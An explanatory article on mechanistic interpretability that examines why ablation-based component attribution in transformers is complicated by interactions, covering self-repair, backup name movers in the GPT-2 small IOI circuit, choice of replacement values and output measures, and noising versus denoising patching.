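# Attributing model behaviour to components when ablation effects interact

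## Components, ablation and why removal effects do not add up

Component attribution means crediting something a neural network does to particular parts of the network. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its output. The main experiment resembles a lesion study in neuroscience. Researchers disable a part, run the model again on the same text and measure how much of the behaviour is lost. Repeating this for every part gives a list of scores, and it is natural to read them as showing where the behaviour comes from.

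That reading is valid only if the losses add up, and often they do not. Removing either of two parts alone may leave a behaviour intact while removing both destroys it, because either part is enough to produce it. A part may also matter only when another part is present to use its output. Anyone who wants to claim that a behaviour is located in one place in a model, such as an auditor, therefore needs to know how removing one part changes the measured effect of removing the others.

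### The parts of a transformer

Almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. At each position it maintains a long vector of numbers, the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token there. Each layer reads the stream, computes a new vector and adds it to the stream. A later layer can therefore cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its negative.

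Within a layer, two blocks add to the stream. The first is the attention block, which is made up of attention heads. At each position, a head spreads a fixed amount of weight over that position and the earlier ones ("attends" to them) and copies information from wherever the weight falls. The second is the MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which handles each position separately. It passes the stream through thousands of neurons, and each neuron adds its own fixed vector, scaled by how strongly the neuron responds. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer as taking the stream x to x′ = x + Attn(x) and then to x′ + MLP(x′). Some models replace the single MLP with several, called experts, and use a few of them for each token.

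Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also work with learned features. They train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to approximate a contribution c by a short weighted sum of directions, c = e + β₁v₁ + … + βₖvₖ. Each direction vᵢ is a feature, βᵢ is its strength on the given text, and e is the part of c that the features miss. Heads, MLP blocks, experts, neurons and features can all serve as components, meaning parts that a researcher can remove separately.

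After the last layer, the model rescales the stream to a standard size (normalisation) and converts it into one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If one token's logit exceeds another's by d, the model gives the first token e^d times the probability of the second. The logit difference, the right answer's logit minus the wrong one's, is therefore a convenient measure of behaviour for a choice between two answers.

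The final stream is a sum of contributions, so a logit is also a sum if we hold the rescaling factor fixed. Each component then has a direct effect, which is the part of the logit that comes directly from its output. A component can also affect the logit indirectly, through later components that use its output.

### Ablation, circuits and the value function

Ablating a component means replacing its output, while the model runs, with a value that does not carry its usual information. The replacement may be zero, an average or the component's output on other text, and the choice affects the result. The component's removal effect is the resulting fall in the measured behaviour. Later layers still run on the altered stream, so the removal effect includes any changes in what they do.

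Let N be the set of candidate components. For any subset S of N, let the value function v(S) be the measured behaviour when the components in S are intact and the other candidates are ablated. The intact model scores v(N), and the removal effect of a set T is v(N) − v(N∖T), where N∖T is the set of candidates outside T. The interaction between two components is the removal effect of the pair minus the sum of their separate removal effects. If the removal effect of every pair and every larger group equals the sum of its members' separate effects, one score per component fully describes the effects of ablation.

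A circuit is a set of components, sometimes with the connections between them, that researchers propose as the mechanism of a behaviour. They ablate everything outside a circuit C and measure v(C) to see how much of the behaviour C can produce by itself.

### The indirect object identification circuit

The standard example comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how it completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". The answer is the indirect object, "Mary", so the task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time. The average logit difference was 3.56, which would make "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

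To ablate a head, Wang and colleagues replaced its output with its average over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. This preserves the head's information about sentence structure but removes its information about which name occurs twice. They found a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes, which together find the names, discard the repeated one and output the one that remains. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero.

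| Class | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Record, at the token after the first "John", which name came just before |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to the token after the first one and so register the repetition |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the repetition signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
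| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute little until the name movers are gone |

Ablating every head except these 26 reduced the logit difference by 0.46, to 87% of its original value. The MLP blocks stayed intact.

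Wang and colleagues found the last class in the table while checking whether they had missed any copies of the name movers, the heads with the largest positive direct effects on the answer. They ablated all three name movers at once, but the logit difference dropped by only 5%. Other heads had changed what they wrote. The negative name movers lowered the logit difference less, and one of them, 10.7, now raised it. Several heads that had helped slightly before became the main contributors. Wang and colleagues picked out eight of them, using a 2% cut-off that they described as arbitrary. Only four of the eight behave much like name movers. Of the other four, two attend equally to both names and two attend mainly to "John".

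Later experiments have reproduced the effect. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the same three heads. In their set-up, the logit difference fell from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct effect of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they held the backups at their outputs from the intact model, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response had been offsetting part of the loss. It is less certain which heads belong to the backup class. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) found that head 10.2 gains importance once the name movers are removed, but three of the four backups most like name movers hardly change.

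### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups were a by-product of dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so favours networks with spares. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ruled this out as a general explanation. They studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport a named player plays. They then ablated one whole attention or MLP layer at a time, replacing its output with outputs from other prompts, and measured the logit of the model's top answer.

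For each layer, McGrath and colleagues compared the direct effect with the loss from ablation. For most prompts and layers the loss was smaller, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also deprive later layers of something they need. Two responses explained the gap. First, a later attention layer increased its contribution. In their worked example, ablating layer 18 made layer 20 contribute more to the same answer. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Second, late MLP layers, which lower the top answer's logit in the intact model (an effect they call erasure), lowered it less once the support for that answer had weakened.

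Together the two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit at the middle layers, where they were strongest. McGrath and colleagues also report that, at layer 23 of 32, a linear fit from direct effect to compensation explained 92% of the variation between prompts. This figure measures how regular the response was at that layer, not how much of the lost logit it restored.

A toy model in the same paper shows that removing a component can have zero effect both when the component has no influence on the output and when it normally produces all of it. Let the output y be the sum of a component's value x and a later response to it. In the erasure case, the response is always −x, so y is always zero and removing x changes nothing. In the self-repair case, the response is zero while x has its normal value but supplies that value when x is missing, so y again stays the same.

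Self-repair is now the general term for the remaining components partly restoring a behaviour after an ablation. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) tested whether it occurs beyond narrow tasks and whole-layer ablations. They ablated single heads in several model families on ordinary text, using a million tokens for many of the models. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in many later-layer heads across models, but it was incomplete on average and erratic from one token to the next. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating the head raised the correct token's logit.

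Part of it involved no component at all. The final normalisation divides the stream by a number proportional to its length, and removing a head usually shortens the stream. Everything still in the stream then counts for slightly more. If s and s′ are the divisors before and after the ablation, and no other component responds, then

change in logit = (s/s′ − 1) × original logit + (s/s′) × change in the head's direct effect.

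If the original logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 and the ratio s/s′ is 1.02, then the first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimated that normalisation made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, measured only on the tokens where each head contributed most. Much of the remaining compensation came from MLP neurons, often a handful out of thousands, that had been suppressing the answer and suppressed it less after the ablation.

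Later measurements confirm that self-repair exists but attribute less of it to normalisation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) attributes at most 4.5% of the response it audited to normalisation in four newer models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. This figure does not directly replace the 30%, because the models were judging statements true or false and the study measured selected neurons and directions. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation factors fixed on IOI, the backups kept about 80% of their growth.

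Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed breakdown in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*. They removed the ten strongest name-retrieving heads of GPT-2 XL on the IOI task and traced 0.97 logits of repair. Of this, 0.32 came from heads that normally suppress the answer and now did so less, 0.51 from increases elsewhere, and the remaining 0.14 from normalisation. They also removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution from Pythia models of different sizes. The 410-million-parameter model made up for all of it and slightly more, while the 12-billion-parameter model lost 0.38 logits at the output. The larger model still has backups, since the loss grew by another 0.30 logits when they prevented its responding heads from adjusting, in a run with somewhat more damage. The evidence for a trend with size covers one templated task, though the OPT family shows the trend too.

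Researchers still disagree about whether backup components switch on at all, and Ahmad and colleagues argue that they do not. They reduced an upstream signal in steps instead of deleting it. If a component switched on only when the signal failed, its response should stay flat until the signal became weak and then rise. They instead found a nearly linear response, which already held in the intact model. On this account, most compensating components oppose the signal all the time, and ablating its source only removes that opposition. On IOI, seven of the ten heads their method could test fit this pattern and three did not. The evidence for linearity is also limited to the range of signal strengths that occur naturally.

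Independent evidence suggests that opposition is common in unmodified models. Patrawala and colleagues found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to write a vector that partly reverses the one the previous layer wrote. GPT-2 is one of the two exceptions, so this mechanism cannot explain the IOI backups.

The dispute matters less for scoring components than it may seem. From here on, a backup is a component whose removal effect grows once another component has been removed. This includes spares that come into use and counterweights, whose removal helps the behaviour while the other component is intact but helps it less or hurts it afterwards. Both kinds of backup make the other component look less important than its direct effect would suggest.

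### A game with three components

The same difficulty arises in a simple system with nothing specific to transformers. Let U be an upstream part, P a primary part that uses U's output, and B a backup that can also use it. The behaviour is present (v = 1) if U and at least one of P and B are intact, and absent (v = 0) otherwise. In the IOI circuit, U corresponds roughly to the S-inhibition heads, P to the name movers and B to the backup name movers, although the real backups only partly compensate for the loss of the name movers, while B fully compensates for the loss of P.

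| Intact components S | Ablated | v(S) | Loss compared with the intact model |
|---|---|---|---|
| U, P, B | none | 1 | 0 |
| U, P | B | 1 | 0 |
| U, B | P | 1 | 0 |
| P, B | U | 0 | 1 |
| U | P, B | 0 | 1 |
| P | U, B | 0 | 1 |
| B | U, P | 0 | 1 |
| none | U, P, B | 0 | 1 |

Removing U lowers performance by 1. Removing either P or B alone has no effect, but removing both lowers performance by 1. The interaction between P and B is therefore 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. P and B are redundant because each can compensate for the loss of the other, so removing both lowers performance by more than the sum of their separate effects.

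Synergy is the opposite case, in which components work only together, so removing both lowers performance by less than the sum of the drops from removing each alone. In the table, once B is gone, removing either U or P lowers performance by 1. Removing both also lowers it by 1, not 2, because the first removal already reduces it to zero. With B intact, U and P do not interact, since the drop is 1 for removing U, 0 for removing P and 1 for removing both. Whether two components interact can thus depend on which others are intact.

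The three single removal effects in the table, 1, 0 and 0, sum to exactly the loss from removing everything, so scores can add up to the right total even when the two components that deliver the behaviour both score zero. Swapping P and B also leaves v unchanged, so calling one of them primary requires knowing what each does in the intact model, such as its direct effect. Wang and colleagues made a related point with two identical circuits whose results the model joins by OR. Either circuit alone reproduces the behaviour, so a researcher who finds one can't tell from that test that the other exists.

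Papers differ in how they use "redundant" and "synergistic". *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which studies a model that classifies particle jets, reports that removing two heads together causes a loss of 0.73, while the losses from removing each one separately sum to 2.24. It calls the pair redundant, but under the definitions above the pair is synergistic.

Whether components appear redundant also depends on how behaviour is measured. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) describes a group of 21 heads in Qwen-VL 7B, a model that takes images and text. Of the answers that changed when all 21 were ablated, 85.5% stayed the same when each head was ablated alone. The corresponding share in PaliGemma 3B, another such model, was 35.3%. By this measure the Qwen-VL heads are strongly redundant, but their effects on the logits could still be additive. Single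 ablations shifted the logits by 0.2 to 1.7, and small shifts can add up to cross a threshold that none crosses alone.

Suppose the game has a fourth component, D, that has no influence on v. Its removal effect is 0, the same as that of P and of B. Gong and colleagues proved that a backup and an irrelevant component can also match in their activations and in how sensitive the output is to them, if both are measured only in the intact model. The difference appears once P is ablated, because removing B then lowers v by 1 and removing D still has no effect. A score of zero from a single ablation may therefore belong to an idle component or to one with a backup.

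## Fixing the claim, the units, the replacement values and the output measure

Before computing v(S), a researcher has to decide what the circuit is supposed to do, which parts count as components, what replaces an ablated output and how to measure the behaviour. Each decision can change which components look important, and some can create or remove an interaction without any change to the model.

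### Four claims about one circuit

"The behaviour lives in this circuit" can mean at least four things. As before, C is the circuit and N the set of candidates.

| Claim | What ablation would have to show |
|---|---|
| C is enough for the behaviour | v(C) is close to v(N) |
| C is needed for it | v(N∖C) is far below v(N) |
| C is specific to it | Removing C damages other behaviours much less |
| C is the only route to it | v(S) is low for every S that lacks any member of C |

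In the three-component game, the circuit {U, P} is sufficient, since v = 1 when only U and P are intact. It is also necessary, since removing both leaves v = 0. {U, B} works as well, so {U, P} is not the only sufficient circuit. If a second behaviour also requires U, removing {U, P} destroys that behaviour too, so the circuit is not specific to the first.

The claim that C is the only route is the hardest to establish, because it covers so many subsets. Ablating each member of C alone is not enough, because restoring a component can lower the output measure in real models. If restoring a component never did so, these single ablations would be enough, since any S that lacks a member of C lies inside N minus that member. On the IOI task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating all 144 heads of GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while ablating only the 26 circuit heads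 lowered it by 4.75. The remaining heads therefore push the model towards the wrong name when the circuit is ablated.

### What counts as a component

Whether a circuit looks specific can depend on the choice of unit. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) built circuits for six tasks, including IOI, addition and science questions, in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. They took the highest-scoring 10% of units for each example, then kept the units that appeared in at least half of the example circuits for each task. They did this once with attention heads and MLP blocks as the units (234 to 1,188 per model) and once with MLP neurons (229,376 to 350,208 per model).

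With heads and blocks, the task circuit covered a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit, but ablating it lowered accuracy on the task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did. With neurons, the coverage was 3.9% and the difference in accuracy was 29.4 points. A second scoring method gave the same contrast. Whole blocks seem to perform computation that every task depends on. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components common to all six circuits were MLP blocks. Neurons separate the tasks better, but the important ones change from example to example.

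IOI was an exception, since ablating its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. One likely reason is that the candidates included no attention heads, which make up the known IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, so the search could not have found that circuit.

In a mixture-of-experts model, the average effect of removing an expert covers both tokens on which the model used it and tokens on which it did not. A researcher can remove an expert by replacing its output or by stopping the model from selecting it. With the second method, another expert takes its place as a backup, so the measured effect depends on both experts.

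Learned features should separate functions that share a neuron, but in Gemma-2-2B, Li and Subramani found feature circuits about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent across examples. The researcher must also decide whether to ablate the error term, which is the part of the activation that the features fail to reconstruct. A larger dictionary tends to split one broad feature into several narrow ones, which divides the effect attributed to it among them.

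### Splitting the weights instead

Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, look for units in the model's weights. They write each weight matrix as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + … + uₖvₖᵀ + Δ,

where each term reads one direction of the input and writes one direction of the output, and Δ is a small remainder. A second network gives every term an importance g between 0 and 1 at each token. Training pushes these values down, while requiring the model's output to stay nearly the same when each term is multiplied by any factor between its g and 1. A term with g = 0 must therefore be removable, wholly or partly, in any combination with other such terms. During training, a search looks for the combination that does the most damage.

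This requirement covers terms whose effects cancel. Suppose removing either of two terms alone changes the output, but removing both does not. A method that tested only the joint removal could discard both terms, whereas this method must keep them.

It does not deal with redundancy in the same way. In the three-component game, {U, P} and {U, B} each meet the requirement, because v stays at 1 whether or not the third component is intact. A decomposition could therefore mark B as unimportant and still meet the requirement, even though it leaves out the route through B.

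Braun and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 terms were in use overall, with an average of 205 at each token position. Most of the attention terms they examined had weight in several heads, which suggests that some computations have no single head to ablate. When they allowed up to eight times as many terms, the number in use stayed about the same, so the terms did not split as learned features do.

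The reconstruction is still weak. Keeping only the terms with non-zero importance raised the model's prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The claim that the terms can be removed "in any combination" also holds only partly. After 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination, the divergence from the original output was 0.83, and after 160 steps it was 25.3. Braun and colleagues doubt that complete resistance to such a search would be desirable.

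### What replaces the missing output

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways an ablation can hurt a model, deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried about the text, and only this loss measures how much the model needed the component. Spoofing is harm from the replacement value itself, which may make later layers process the text as if it were a different one or may conflict with what other components supply.

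Li and Janson therefore proposed optimal ablation, which replaces the component's output with the constant

a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M(x; a), M(x))].

Here M(x) is the model's prediction on text x, M(x; a) is its prediction when the component's output is fixed at a, and L measures the difference between them. Gradient descent finds a*, usually starting from the mean. Because a constant carries no information about x, any extra loss under zero, mean or resampled ablation must come from spoofing.

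The comparison of the methods used the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on the IOI task. In the table, a(x) is the component's normal output, and the last column shows how much of the measured loss remains under optimal ablation.

| Ablation | Replacement for a(x) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Optimal-ablation loss as a share of this method's loss (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
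| Zero | 0 | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | The average of a over the task's texts | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Resampled | a(x′), for another text x′ drawn at random | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Counterfactual | a(x*), where x* is x with its names changed | 1 | 88.9% |
| Optimal | The constant a* | 0.907 | 100% |

For the median component, then, almost nine-tenths of the loss under zero ablation was spoofing.

The choice of ablation method also changed how good the published IOI circuit looked. Under mean, resampled and counterfactual ablation, Li and Janson found circuits with fewer connections and a loss 84–85% lower than the published circuit's. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower, so the published circuit was close to the best available.

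One drawback of optimal ablation is that the best constant for one head depends on which other heads are ablated. A researcher must either refit the constants for every S, which makes each v(S) a slightly different intervention, or use constants that are no longer optimal. The method also gives the smallest loss of any replacement that ignores the text. It is therefore a cautious test of whether a circuit is needed, but ablating everything else this way is a generous test of whether the circuit is enough.

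Closely related ablation methods can give different results. A circuit's faithfulness is v(C) as a share of v(N), and it was 87% for the IOI circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) shows that faithfulness depends on the ablation procedure. It was lower under resampled ablation than under mean ablation, and under mean ablation it rose with the number of sentences averaged. Ablating connections instead of whole heads also changed it.

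Other results hold when the replacement method changes. When Gong and colleagues ranked heads in a way that took account of what happens once other heads are removed, the chance that a known IOI backup outranked another head stayed between 0.941 and 0.974 under four replacement methods. When they ranked heads by single removal effects, that chance ranged from 0.603 with zero ablation to 0.753 with mean ablation. *Beyond Importance* (2026) compares swapping a component's content with deleting it, on factual recall in GPT-2 small. Zero and mean ablation gave the same classification of the two groups of components it focuses on, although the size of the contrast differed. Li and Subramani's conclusions about heads and neurons also held under both methods.

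### Two findings that depended on the intervention

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, looked for attention heads that become important when further training turns a model into one that writes out its reasoning. They tested a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on problems from the AMC, an American mathematics competition. Its score fell from 66.2 to 59.0 when they zero-ablated heads that had emerged in the further training, and to 53.0 when they instead zero-ablated heads found only in the original model's circuit. In a pilot that used mean ablation on two matched sets of five heads, both sets lowered the score from about 60 to about 50, so the difference between the groups disappeared.

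Park and colleagues split a head's output into its average across prompts and a part that varies with the text. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the second. They add that open-ended solutions vary so much in length, content and stage of reasoning that there is no obvious set of texts to average over. They therefore kept zero ablation and treated a large loss only as evidence that the model needs the heads when their output is removed completely.

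That is a defensible reading, but the poor separation in the pilot was one of their reasons for choosing zero ablation. If a researcher picks a method because it separates two groups, the separation is weaker evidence that the groups differ. The comparison is also imprecise because the starting scores differed.

The second case concerns patching, which copies a component's output from one run of the model into another. Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, studied IOI in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with five pairs of sentences in which two people swap roles. For each pair, a search found six heads or MLP blocks to copy from the first sentence's run into the second's. Copying them moved the second sentence's logit difference at least 96% of the way to the first's in four pairs, and 67% of the way in the fifth.

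Khemais then zeroed the same six parts while the model read the first sentence. The effects of patching and ablation differed by 0.224 to 0.852 across the five pairs, on a scale where 1 is full recovery, so the two methods did not measure the same thing.

Patching a component can have a smaller or larger effect than zero-ablating it. Suppose a component adds 5 to an answer's logit on the first sentence and 4 on the second, and later layers do not respond to changes in its output. Patching its output from one sentence into the other changes the logit by 1, while zero ablation on the first sentence changes it by 5. If the component instead adds 1 on the first sentence and −1 on the second, patching changes the logit by 2 and zero ablation changes it by 1.

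Replacing the output with its average over the two sentences would move the logit by 0.5 in the first case and by 1 in the second, half the patching effect each time. Mean ablation is closer to patching than zero ablation is, because mean ablation and patching both exclude whatever the component contributes equally to every text. The choice of sentence pair also affects the amount of interaction measured in a patching experiment.

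### States the model never enters

A common objection to ablation is that it puts the model into states that no text produces. Training did not prepare later layers for these states, so the effect of removing a component may reflect their abnormal response rather than the component's normal role.

Such states can also create interactions. Suppose that on real text two components' outputs, a and b, always equal the same positive number t. A later neuron computes max(0, b − a), which is then always zero, and subtracts the result from the answer's logit. Zeroing a makes the neuron fire and lowers the logit by t, while zeroing b or both leaves the logit unchanged. The interaction is 0 − t − 0 = −t, which counts as synergy even though the neuron responsible never fires in the intact model. Resampling doesn't fully solve this, because the neuron still fires whenever the new value of a is below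 t.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily interventions produce unnatural states. If the natural activations fill a disc of radius r, combining the first coordinate of one point with the second coordinate of another can give a point r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. They also tested three common interventions on trained models. All three moved activations away from their natural distribution, though none was a simple head ablation.

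They separate harmless shifts from harmful ones. If a shift does not affect later layers, it cannot affect a claim about the output, though it may still affect a claim about an intermediate step. A harmful shift can activate a hidden pathway that is inactive on natural inputs. In their example, an intervention changes a small network's answer from class B to class A, as the researcher's hypothesis predicts. In one of the two cases, the change happens only through a neuron that no natural input activates.

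A harmful shift may also go unnoticed, because an ablation that seems harmless on one set of prompts may do damage on another. In an extended version of the example, the altered network still answers A in most contexts, but a context signal of 0.8, which is too weak to change any natural answer, switches it to class C.

One way to answer the objection that ablation puts a model in unnatural states is to claim only what the model does without the ablated components. Someone who plans to delete a set of heads from a deployed model needs to know this, because the model will normally run in those states after the deletion. The objection matters more when a researcher uses the same ablation to explain how the intact model works.

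Another reply is to keep altered activations closer to natural ones, as counterfactual and optimal ablation both try to do. Grant and colleagues add a penalty that pulls altered activations towards natural ones that represent the same facts. On a synthetic task, this cut the distance from the natural distribution from 0.032 to 0.007 with no loss of accuracy, and smaller distances were associated with better performance on classes left out of the fitting. The penalty is designed for trained interventions, so it does not apply directly to deleting a head. Grant and colleagues also warn that a smaller distance does not rule out hidden pathways. They advise reporting how far activations moved and repeating the test in different contexts.

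### How the output measure creates interactions

Suppose two heads each add 2 logits to the right answer's lead over the only alternative, so the lead is 4 with both heads, 2 with one and 0 with neither. The heads do not interact in logits. They do interact in other common measures, such as probability, because a lead of d gives the right answer a probability of 1/(1 + e^−d), which is not linear in d.

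| Measure | Both heads | One head | Neither | Cost of removing one | Cost of removing both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.101 | 0.482 | 0.280 |
| Log probability | −0.018 | −0.127 | −0.693 | 0.109 | 0.675 | 0.457 |
| Accuracy, with ties broken at random | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

By every measure except the logit difference, the heads look redundant. The sign of the interaction can also change with the lead that remains when both heads are removed. If that lead is −4 instead of 0, the probability is 0.500 with both heads, 0.119 with one and 0.018 with neither. Removing one head then lowers the probability by 0.381 and removing both lowers it by 0.482, so the interaction is −0.280 and the same heads look synergistic. If the lead is −2, the interaction in probability is exactly zero.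 A set of prompts of mixed difficulty could therefore show redundancy, synergy or neither, depending on the proportion of each kind.

The general reason is curvature. Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved that the interaction between a component and the routes that bypass it is

δ_Mᵀ H δ_B.

Here δ_M is the change in what the component writes, δ_B is the change in what reaches the stream by other routes, and H is the average curvature of the output measure as a function of the stream. If the measure is linear over the relevant range, H is zero and so is the interaction. Converting logits to probabilities adds curvature that has nothing to do with how the components work. Logit differences avoid this, but later layers and the final normalisation can still add curvature. An interaction in logits is therefore better evidence about the model than one in probability or accuracy.

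A smaller choice that also matters is whether to compare the ablated model's output with the correct answer or, as Li and Janson do, with the intact model's own prediction. Removing a head that suppresses the correct answer counts as an improvement under the first comparison but as damage under the second.

Faithfulness also depends on the order of averaging. Suppose the intact model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit alone gives 3 and 1.2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's average gives a faithfulness of 84%, while averaging the two sentences' ratios gives 97.5%.

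### Choices to record in advance

Researchers can avoid choosing a method for the result it gives by writing down these decisions before the first ablation. It also helps to name a second replacement method in advance and report both results. The last column shows the corresponding choices in the original IOI study.

| Decision | What to record | Original IOI study |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Which of the four claims is at stake, and which other behaviours should survive | The circuit is enough for most of the logit difference |
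| Candidates | The units, the token positions, whether to cut whole outputs or single connections, and what stays intact | Attention heads at specific token positions, with MLP blocks intact |
| Replacement | The formula, the reference texts and their number, and whether to refit constants for each S | Mean ablation over sentences with unrelated names |
| Prompts | The texts for the main test and the other contexts for checking it | Template sentences with two names |
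| Output measure | The formula, the standard of comparison and the order of averaging | Average logit difference between the two names |
| Cut-off | How large an effect must be to count, and the control set to compare it with | 2% for backup heads |

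## Testing whether one-at-a-time scores can be trusted

Ablating each of n candidates alone takes n runs per prompt, while measuring every subset would take 2ⁿ. Before relying on the n individual scores, a researcher needs to know whether they predict what happens when several components are missing at once. Two checks require little extra compute. The first is to score each component in two different ways and compare the results. The second is to remove a set of components together and compare the combined effect with the sum of their separate scores.

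### Noising and denoising

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish two directions of patching, noising and denoising. Both use a clean text that produces the behaviour and a corrupted text in which some detail, such as the names, is changed so that the behaviour disappears. Noising runs the model on the clean text but replaces one component's output with its output from the corrupted run. This is counterfactual ablation, so the resulting loss is a removal effect. Denoising runs the model on the corrupted text, copies in the component's clean output and measures how much of the behaviour returns.

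Noising and denoising can pick out different components. Suppose a later component produces the answer only if components A and B both supply clean outputs. Noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one doesn't restore it. If the later component needs only one of them, noising A or B alone does nothing, while denoising either one restores the behaviour. Backup components resemble this second case, so noising tends to miss them.

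Denoising also favours late components, because an output copied from the clean run already contains what earlier layers contributed to it. In Heimersheim and Nanda's toy example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer but denoising the head alone does not, although noising either one destroys it.

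### Four runs for one component

Vaidyanathan and colleagues worked out exactly how the two scores differ. They use terms from causal mediation analysis, which studies how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. The loss from noising is the natural indirect effect, and the gain from denoising is the pure indirect effect. Computing both takes four forward passes. In the table, M is the component under test, and the last column is for the case where M is P, the primary part in the three-component game.

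| Run | Text for the rest of the model | M's output | Behaviour | If M is P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | Clean | y₁₁ | 1 |
| Noising | Clean | Corrupted | y₁₀ | 1 |
| Denoising | Corrupted | Clean | y₀₁ | 1 |
| Corrupted | Corrupted | Corrupted | y₀₀ | 0 |

The definitions are then

natural indirect effect = y₁₁ − y₁₀,

pure indirect effect = y₀₁ − y₀₀,

and subtracting one from the other gives

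natural indirect effect = pure indirect effect + (y₁₁ − y₁₀ − y₀₁ + y₀₀).

The term in brackets, the mediated interaction, measures how much M's effect changes when the rest of the model processes the clean text instead of the corrupted text. For P, the natural indirect effect is 0, because B supplies the answer in the noising run. The pure indirect effect is 1, because P's copied output comes from a run in which U was working. The mediated interaction is therefore −1.

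The mediated interaction has the opposite sign to the interaction between two ablated components. A negative value means that M and the rest of the model are redundant, and a positive value means that M's effect depends on the rest of the model.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues computed both scores for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 IOI prompts, using corrupted sentences with three unrelated names. The table shows six of them. Effects are in logits, and ranks run from the most helpful head to the most harmful.

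| Head | Class | Pure indirect effect (rank) | Natural indirect effect (rank) | Mediated interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | +2.575 (1) | +0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | +1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | +0.481 (4) | +0.113 (20) | −0.368 |
| 5.5 | Induction | +0.020 (19) | +1.082 (2) | +1.062 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | +1.214 (1) | +1.236 |
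| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | +0.365 |

Head 9.9 keeps just 11% of its pure indirect effect when scored by noising, and head 9.6 changes sign. A researcher who relied on noising would therefore list head 9.6, one of the circuit's main name movers, among the heads that hurt the task. These results are evidence against Heimersheim and Nanda's argument that backups weaken a component's score without hiding it, which they based on the Hydra study's finding that backups restore only about 70% of the loss.

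Denoising has the opposite problem. The nine previous-token, induction and duplicate-token heads all rank in the top 26 by noising, but only head 5.5 ranks there by denoising. These heads detect a repeated name, and the corrupted sentences contain no repeated name, so restoring one of these heads gives the later heads little to use. A large gap between a component's two scores means that its importance depends on the state of the rest of the model, not that one score is a corrected version of the other.

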